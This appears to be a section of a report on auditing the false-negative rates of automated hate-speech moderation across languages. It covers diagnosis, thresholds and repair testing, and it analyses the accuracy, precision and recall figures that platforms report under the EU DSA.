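To check the input, the auditor can have native speakers transcribe the posts that the detector missed, then run the detector on the complete text. If it now flags 25 of 60 missed posts, lost input probably accounts for those 25. Testing the full machine transcript separately shows whether the problem is poor transcription or the length limit. The auditor should also test complete transcripts of harmless posts, because a longer text may raise the score whatever it says. The repair is a better transcription model, a higher limit, or software that splits a long post into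 sections and scores each one. Scoring sections gives the detector more chances to flag a harmless post, so the FPR may rise.

If the detector misses posts even with complete text, the training data may be the cause. The auditor can use the AUC to compare how well the scores separate harmful from harmless posts in each group. A low AUC in one language suggests that the model hasn't learned to recognize abuse in that language. With access to the training data, the auditor can also count the examples for each group and have native speakers relabel a sample, since past reviewers may have marked abuse as harmless. Fixing the problem means correcting those labels, adding examples and retraining. This can take months, and PolyGuard's results in Arabic and Hindi suggest it may not be enough.

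A group with a high AUC and a high FNR probably has a threshold problem. The auditor can confirm this by recalculating the FNR and FPR at several thresholds, and the platform can then recalibrate the scores or set a different threshold for that group.

Human review can also be the underlying cause. For example, a platform with few Amharic-speaking reviewers might raise the Amharic threshold to keep the review queue short. The logs should show how long flagged posts wait in each language, how often reviewers clear them, and when and why someone changed a threshold. A second reviewer who is fluent in the language can check a sample of the cleared posts. If capacity is the problem, the platform needs more reviewers who know the language or a better way to send them the right posts.

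The last possibility is that the detector applies the rule correctly but the rule leaves people out, as HateCheck's definition did by omitting immigration status. To check for this, policy specialists can judge the missed posts against the written rule without seeing the detector's results. If they also find that the posts don't break the rule, retraining the detector won't help. The platform would have to change the rule, then update the detector and the reference labels to match. If the detector is a language model with the rule in its prompt, an auditor can test the new wording in a few hours.

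These causes can occur together. A language may have both bad transcripts and too little training data, and fixing the transcripts may reveal how serious the data shortage is.

### Should groups have different thresholds?

A separate threshold is the quickest repair, but it can cause many wrongful removals. Suppose users write 100,000 posts a month in one language, 1,000 of them harmful:

| Threshold | Misses | FNR | Wrongful flags | FPR |
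|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.8** | 300 | 30% | 990 | 1% |
| **0.6** | 100 | 10% | 3,960 | 4% |

Lowering the threshold catches 200 more harmful posts but wrongly flags 2,970 more harmless ones, or about 15 for each extra catch. If the platform removes flagged posts automatically, the people it is trying to protect may lose many of their own posts. The platform could instead send posts that score between 0.6 and 0.8 to reviewers, but that adds 3,170 posts a month to their queue. If the reviewers can handle only 1,000 more a month, most of the added posts will wait.

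One objection is that different thresholds are unfair to authors, because two people may post equally borderline jokes with the same score and only one loses the post. This is a serious problem if the threshold depends on the author's religion or ethnicity, which the platform would also have to know or guess.

The objection is much weaker for languages. When a classifier gives harmless sentences far higher scores in Portuguese than in French, a single threshold treats their speakers unequally, and separate thresholds correct a fault in the scores. For thresholds set by target group, the strength of the objection is in between. These thresholds don't depend on who wrote the post, but critics could still object that the platform protects some groups more strictly than others.

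Using different thresholds also has practical problems. The platform has to identify the language or target correctly, which is difficult with mixed or coded posts, and users could add a few words in another language to get a more lenient threshold. A threshold chosen using 30 harmful posts may mostly reflect chance. If the detector can't tell harmful posts from harmless ones in a language, no threshold will give good results. Different thresholds are therefore best for languages with a high AUC and enough labelled posts, preferably as a temporary measure while the developers correct the scores.

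### Testing the repair on fresh posts

After a repair, the auditor needs new posts, because the developers may have trained the detector on the old ones.

Chance can also make an ineffective repair look successful. Suppose a detector has a true FNR of 20% in each of ten languages, and the auditor tests 50 harmful posts per language. By chance alone, the worst language will show an FNR of about 29% on average. If the platform then makes a repair for that language that has no effect, the next test on new posts will probably show an FNR of about 20%.

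Running the old and new versions on the same fresh posts avoids this. Suppose the old version misses 60 of 200 harmful posts and the new one misses 30. If the new version catches 35 posts that the old one missed, and misses 5 that the old one caught, the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor should also run both versions on harmless posts and on posts from the other groups, because a repair for one language can increase errors in another. People who write abuse also change their wording, so the auditor should repeat the test with newly collected posts every few months.

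## Reporting false-negative rates

Readers can't do much with a false-negative rate unless they know what sample it came from and how many harmless posts the detector also flagged. If a platform reports that its detector misses 12% of hate speech, the figure could be based on 40 harmful posts or 4,000, and could cover only English slurs or every kind of hate speech in every language. The platform could also have reached 12% by flagging so much that it removed thousands of harmless posts.

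### What to publish with the rate

An auditor should publish these details with every FNR:

- The written rule and its date, the category of harm, and whether a "catch" means that the detector flagged the post or that the platform removed it.
- The number of harmful posts and the number of misses. Readers can calculate the rate from these counts, but they can't recover the counts from the rate.
- How the auditor chose the posts, and whether each one counts equally or by its views.
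- Who labelled the posts, how they settled disagreements, and how often they agreed in each group.
- The detector's version and threshold.
- The dates of the posts and of the test, since detectors, rules and abuse all change.
- A 95% confidence interval.
- The FPR at the same threshold, on harmless posts from the same group.

For a weighted sample, the auditor should report the counts and weights for each stratum, not just the total counts. A single low-scoring miss may represent hundreds of others, so readers need to see whether the FNR depends on one or two posts. When comparing groups, the auditor should report each group's FNR, because neither the difference nor the ratio is enough alone.

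### A model table

In this invented example, an auditor tests version 4.2 of a platform's hate speech detector on random samples of posts from September 2026. A post counts as harmful if it breaks the platform's hate speech policy of 1 August 2026, and as caught if it scores above the threshold the platform uses for sending posts to reviewers. Two native speakers label each post without seeing the detector's decision, and a policy specialist settles disagreements. The auditor decided beforehand not to publish a false-negative rate based on fewer than 100 harmful posts.

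| | German | Polish | Maltese |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Posts labelled** | 40,000 | 40,000 | 1,200 |
| **Harmful posts** | 400 | 320 | 9 |
| **Misses** | 48 | 80 | 3 |
| **FNR** | 12% | 25% | Not measured |
| **95% interval for the FNR** | 9% to 16% | 21% to 30% | Not measured |
| **Harmless posts** | 39,600 | 39,680 | 1,191 |
| **Wrongful flags** | 396 | 357 | 12 |
| **FPR** | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
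| **Annotator agreement (kappa)** | 0.74 | 0.71 | Not measured |

The detector misses about twice as large a share of hate speech in Polish as in German. Its false-positive rates in the two languages are almost the same, so a general tendency to flag more German content doesn't explain the gap.

With 3 misses out of 9, the Maltese FNR would be 33%, but the interval would run from 12% to 65%, so the detector could be as good in Maltese as in German or much worse than in Polish. The auditor can still report the Maltese FPR, because harmless posts are plentiful.

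### Why "not measured" isn't zero

If someone loads this table into a spreadsheet that turns missing values into zeros, Maltese will appear to have an FNR of 0%, the best of the three. If the table gave recall instead, the zero would mean the detector missed everything.

Averages can also hide the problem. The average FNR for German and Polish is 18.5%, but counting Maltese as zero lowers it to 12.3%, so the platform looks better because it failed to measure a language. Pooling the posts avoids the false zero, but the nine Maltese posts then barely affect the result. The pooled FNR is 17.8% without them and 18.0% with them, and it would have been only 18.8% if the detector had missed all nine.

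The auditor should therefore write "not measured", give the reason and the raw counts, and list the languages covered beside any average. It also helps to state how many posts a measurement would require labeling. At this base rate, the auditor would have to label about 13,300 Maltese posts to find 100 harmful ones.

Official reports can contain false zeros. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) corrects the previous report's count of notices about child sexual abuse and exploitation on Google Maps from 0 to 107, and attributes the mistake to a reporting error. This figure was a count of notices, not an error rate, but readers of the earlier report could not have known that the zero was wrong.

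People who reuse the data can add to the confusion. Maynard's public dashboard, which combines reports from 33 online services, treats empty cells as "zero or not applicable". That may be harmless for a count of government orders, but the dashboard also covers accuracy, precision and recall, where an empty cell can mean that nobody measured the value.

### When two platforms' figures are comparable

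Two platforms' FNRs are comparable if the audits used the same definitions of harm and of a catch, covered the same period, and sampled the same way from everything users posted, including posts the platform blocked at upload. The labels should come from the same annotators, or from teams that mostly agree on posts they both labeled.

Even then, readers need the FPRs, because the platform with the lower FNR may just have a lower threshold.

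Two platforms' false-negative rates may also differ because one platform's users post cruder abuse that is easier to catch. Running both platforms' detectors on the same set of posts would show which detector is better, while sampling live traffic from each platform would show what share of its abuse gets through. The better detector may still miss a larger share if the abuse on its platform is harder to catch.

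The gap in false-negative rate (FNR) between two languages may be easier to compare across platforms than the rates themselves. If one platform's annotators are stricter than the other's in both German and Polish, both of its FNRs could rise by a similar amount, leaving the gap roughly unchanged. Stricter annotation in only one language would change the gap.

### What EU law requires

Article 15(1)(e) of the DSA requires providers to publish information about their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. Under Article 42(2)(c), very large platforms must break these indicators down by each official language of the member states.

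At first, platforms could choose their own indicators. *Is The Digital Services Act Truly A Transparency Machine?* (Zornetta, 2024) compared the reports of 19 services. TikTok's "error rate" was the share of videos and ads that it reinstated after an appeal. X gave overturn rates for all suspensions, Google used samples, and Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat mostly described their systems in words. Rates based on appeals against removals leave out posts that moderation missed.

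*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template that applies to data from 1 July 2025 onwards. The template has separate rows for accuracy, precision and recall, which very large platforms must fill in for each official language. The instructions in Annex II also require separate rows for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier, and an explanation of how the platform calculated the figures.

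Annex II comes closest to requiring an audit of uneven misses in its instructions for a free-text field on accuracy. Providers should describe, "where possible", how their error rates vary between groups "such as demographic categories or types of products". They may also include indicators listed in the annex, one of which is "miss rate or false negative rate". A platform can leave out demographic groups if it decides that measuring them isn't possible, and its whole answer, including its methods, must fit into 5,000 characters.

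The numerical part of the template has other gaps that matter for an FNR:

- It has no rows for recall by category of harm. If a detector catches 950,000 of 1,000,000 spam posts but only 2,000 of 10,000 hateful ones, its overall recall is 94%, and readers won't see that its recall for hate speech is 20%.
- It has no columns for the number of harmful posts or a confidence interval. A platform can put these in the column for contextual information.
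- If only the images in a post break the rules, the post doesn't count towards the figures for any language. Hateful memes whose text is harmless could therefore be missing from the language breakdown.

The rule for empty cells also doesn't cover a platform that has to report recall in Maltese but has too few posts to measure it. A provider leaves a row blank if the requirement doesn't apply to its service and enters 0 if the result is zero. The most honest solution is to leave the value blank and give the reason in the contextual column, because under the instructions, a report with missing parts is incomplete unless the provider gives "a specific and objective reason".

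The template requires a measure of exposure, such as prevalence, but that measure can be low even if the detector misses most attacks on a small group.

### "Recall for automatically removed content"

Annex II requires platforms to report "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content". Reviewers can estimate precision by checking a sample of removals and counting the mistakes. But recall also depends on how many harmful posts the system missed, which reviewers cannot determine from removed posts alone.

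Suppose, with invented numbers, that users upload 2,000 harmful posts. The platform's software removes 860 of them without human involvement and flags another 240, which reviewers then remove. Reviewers remove 100 more after user reports, and 800 stay up. The platform could report any of these as its recall:

| What the platform divides | Calculation | "Recall" |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful posts the software removed, by harmful posts among its own removals** | 860/860 | 100% |
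| **Harmful posts the software removed, by all harmful posts anyone removed** | 860/1,200 | 72% |
| **Harmful posts the software flagged or removed, by all harmful posts** | 1,100/2,000 | 55% |
| **Harmful posts the software removed, by all harmful posts** | 860/2,000 | 43% |

The most literal reading gives every system 100%, however bad it is. The 72% is the software's share of the moderation work, and the 800 posts that stayed up don't affect it. Only the 55% and the 43% are recall in the usual sense, and both require a sample of the posts that nobody removed.

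The drafters probably meant the 43%, since the annex lists recall beside "hit rate" and "true positive rate", which are standard names for the same measure. But it isn't the best measure of detection, because it counts as misses the 240 posts that the software correctly sent to reviewers. A cautious platform that leaves most final decisions to people would appear to detect very little.

### The first harmonised reports

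In February 2026, platforms published their first reports in the new format, covering the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the reports of the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. The first three columns below are the platforms' own figures. The last is an estimate, calculated from those figures, of the share of posts in each platform's test that were harmful.

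| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of harmful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Facebook** | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| **Instagram** | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| **LinkedIn** | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 3% to 10% |
| **Pinterest** | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| **Snapchat** | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| **TikTok** | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| **X** | 98.84% | 99.8% | 98.65% | 75% |
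| **YouTube, user content** | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1% |
| **YouTube, advertisements** | 97.7% | 96.27% | 99.96% | 59% |

The calculation works because accuracy, precision and recall all come from the same four counts of correct and incorrect decisions. If a platform used one set of posts for all three, then:

harmful share = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision)/precision]

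The platforms seem to have measured recall on very different samples. Only about 1% of the posts behind Facebook's figures were harmful, which is plausible for ordinary traffic. For TikTok it was 96%, which looks much more like a set of posts that moderators had already found. If so, TikTok's recall doesn't account for harmful posts that nobody had found. Facebook's recall of 52% may therefore be more accurate than TikTok's 93.8%, although it looks far worse.

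Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy, but these figures can't all come from the same set of posts. With that precision and recall, accuracy would have to be at least about 89%, even allowing for rounding. Snapchat may have averaged several systems or used different samples for different measures.

YouTube's recall for user content is the strangest figure. Taken literally, it means that YouTube's systems missed 9,985 of every 10,000 harmful items, while its systems for advertisements missed four. The accuracy of 98.92% doesn't show that detection worked, because a detector that never flagged anything would have scored the same on those posts. An FNR of 99.85% is hard to believe if it covers everything YouTube detects. Perhaps YouTube counted a catch only when software removed something with no human involvement. Trujillo and colleagues don't identify the cause, but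 they question how to interpret and compare the figures given this contrast. An average of YouTube's two recall figures would be about 50%, which is far from the recall of either system.

The language breakdown was incomplete as well. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, LinkedIn covered 22 and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. (The study is inconsistent about LinkedIn, which it elsewhere describes as reporting by country.) Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of its content. Figures by country are a poor substitute. A figure for Belgium combines posts in Dutch, French and German, so a detector could fail on the few German posts with little effect on the total.

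The European Commission was more positive about the new format, writing in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that people can now easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. But even the volumes are uncertain. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content for breaking its terms, while the EU's public database of moderation decisions contained only about 170,000 of them.

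### TikTok's 97.6%

In its report for the same period, TikTok described its automated decisions as highly precise, with 97.6% confirmed as correct, according to Social Media Today. As with Meta's enforcement precision, missed posts don't affect this figure. If 976 of 1,000 removals are correct, the FNR is 9% if the detector missed 100 harmful posts and 91% if it missed 10,000. The 97.6% also combines all languages and violation types.

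Readers would also need to know who confirmed the decisions. In 2024, TikTok counted an automated decision as accurate unless the platform reinstated the content after an appeal. If TikTok still does this, a wrongful removal counts as accurate whenever the user doesn't appeal.

A bigger problem with TikTok's 93.8% recall is that Social Media Today also reports 93.8% as the share of all violating content that TikTok's automated systems acted on without human review. These are probably the same number. TikTok can only count the violating content it knows about, so the figure would be the share of that content handled by software alone, like the 72% in the invented example. The other 6.2% would then be content that people helped to remove, and TikTok wouldn't have reported any missed posts.

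The next round of reports was due in August 2026. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* links to new ones from Google, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat and X, among others. According to Social Media Today (2026), TikTok's August update lists around 104 million removals in the first half of the year, 94.1% of them automated without human review. The article doesn't give precision or recall. It reports that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024, so the platform relies on its detectors more than it used to. If TikTok's reported recall for the first half of 2026 is also 94.1%, the company is almost certainly reporting the software's share of removals as recall.

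### Does the DSA ask for the wrong metrics?

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, a former trust and safety data scientist at the design company Canva, distinguishes operational metrics from evaluation metrics. Operational metrics include the number of removals or appeals, while evaluation metrics, such as precision and recall, require someone to judge whether the decisions were right.

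One of Davy's examples is Meta's enforcement against nudity and sexual activity in late 2024, when actions roughly doubled to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Meta may have been removing more harmless posts, but the counts can't show how many because not everyone appeals, and they show even less about how many violations Meta missed.

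Davy traces the problem to how the law came about. In 2020, the Commission asked companies which metrics they already published voluntarily, and the list in its questionnaire closely resembles what the DSA later required. Davy accepts that Article 15(1)(e) is an exception, but considers the information platforms had published under it essentially meaningless.

This is a fair criticism of the DSA itself, which never mentions recall, but it is too strong for the reports that platforms now have to publish. Davy writes that the implementing regulation prescribed a format but "did not touch on metric definitions", and that precision and recall were unlikely to appear in the basic transparency reports. According to the European Commission's page *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*, the regulation standardises content as well as format.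 The template names precision and recall, and all eight platforms published overall figures for both in February 2026.

Davy is still right about definitions. The template names recall without specifying which posts belong in the denominator, so Google could report both 0.15% and 99.96% for YouTube. Fixing this would be easier than changing the law. The Commission could revise the instructions to require a random sample of unflagged posts, along with the number of misses and the interval. Trujillo and colleagues also recommend more precise definitions and automatic checks before publication. A simple check could have caught Snapchat's impossible combination.

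### Reasons for withholding figures

Platforms were reluctant to publish error rates long before the DSA. In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook urged it to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures. Davy points out that the company was already using these measures internally.

Ambiguity makes false-negative rates hard to measure, but a platform can show how much it matters by reporting the rate under both a unanimous and a majority vote of its annotators. If the platform publishes nothing, readers can't tell whether the problem is hard or the detector is bad.

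A platform could also object that the figures would help people evade detection. This is a good reason not to publish missed phrases or exact threshold scores. It is a weaker reason to withhold an FNR for Polish, because that rate doesn't reveal how to word a post. Someone might switch to a language with a high FNR, but regular users often already know where enforcement is weak, as some Quechua speakers told researchers. The platform can publish the rates and a version number, and share the more sensitive details confidentially with regulators and auditors.

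Cost is a more serious objection, especially for small languages. To measure an FNR of about 20% to within 5 percentage points, an auditor needs about 246 harmful posts. If 1% of posts are harmful, that means labelling about 24,600 random posts per language, or 590,000 for all 24. Stratified sampling could perhaps halve the work, and language models could do much of the labelling. At 100,000 labels a day, the top of the range Pinterest's researchers considered for measuring prevalence, all 590,000 would take about six days. People fluent in each language would still have to check the model's labels, and they may be harder to find for Maltese than for German. But only platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have to report by language, and they can probably afford this.

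Platforms may also fear that reporting recall accurately will make them look worse than competitors that define it more flatteringly. This fear seems reasonable, since a careless reader of the February reports would conclude that TikTok's detectors are almost twice as good as Facebook's. The best remedy is to make every platform measure recall the same way. If only the platforms that measure it properly stop publishing, only the flattering figures will remain.

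### Independent audits and Ofcom

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Zornetta (2026) considers this one of the law's most significant innovations, because outsiders could not verify platforms' claims about themselves.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 platforms and search engines. On Article 42(2), whose requirements include accuracy indicators by language, auditors gave three negative opinions and seven that were positive with comments. Some services hadn't published these indicators, and some auditors also found that published figures didn't match the companies' internal data. The share of negative opinions on this article fell from about 31% to 14% in a year.

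This improvement is weak evidence that the error rates are correct. The audits covered reports from before the new template, and an auditor who confirms that a platform published its recall may not have checked whether the number is correct. KPMG found that auditors' methods ranged from testing a company's internal controls to testing the results directly, and that some audit reports didn't specify the method used for each obligation. To verify an FNR, auditors would have to draw their own sample of unflagged posts and have native speakers label it.

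Britain's regulator, Ofcom, published its first codes of practice on illegal content under the Online Safety Act in December 2024. They recommend that certain services use hash matching to find known images of child sexual abuse, and configure it to strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall. The codes set no minimum for either. Recall here means the share of copies of known images that the system recognises, so a service could meet the recommendation and still miss most hate speech in a particular language.
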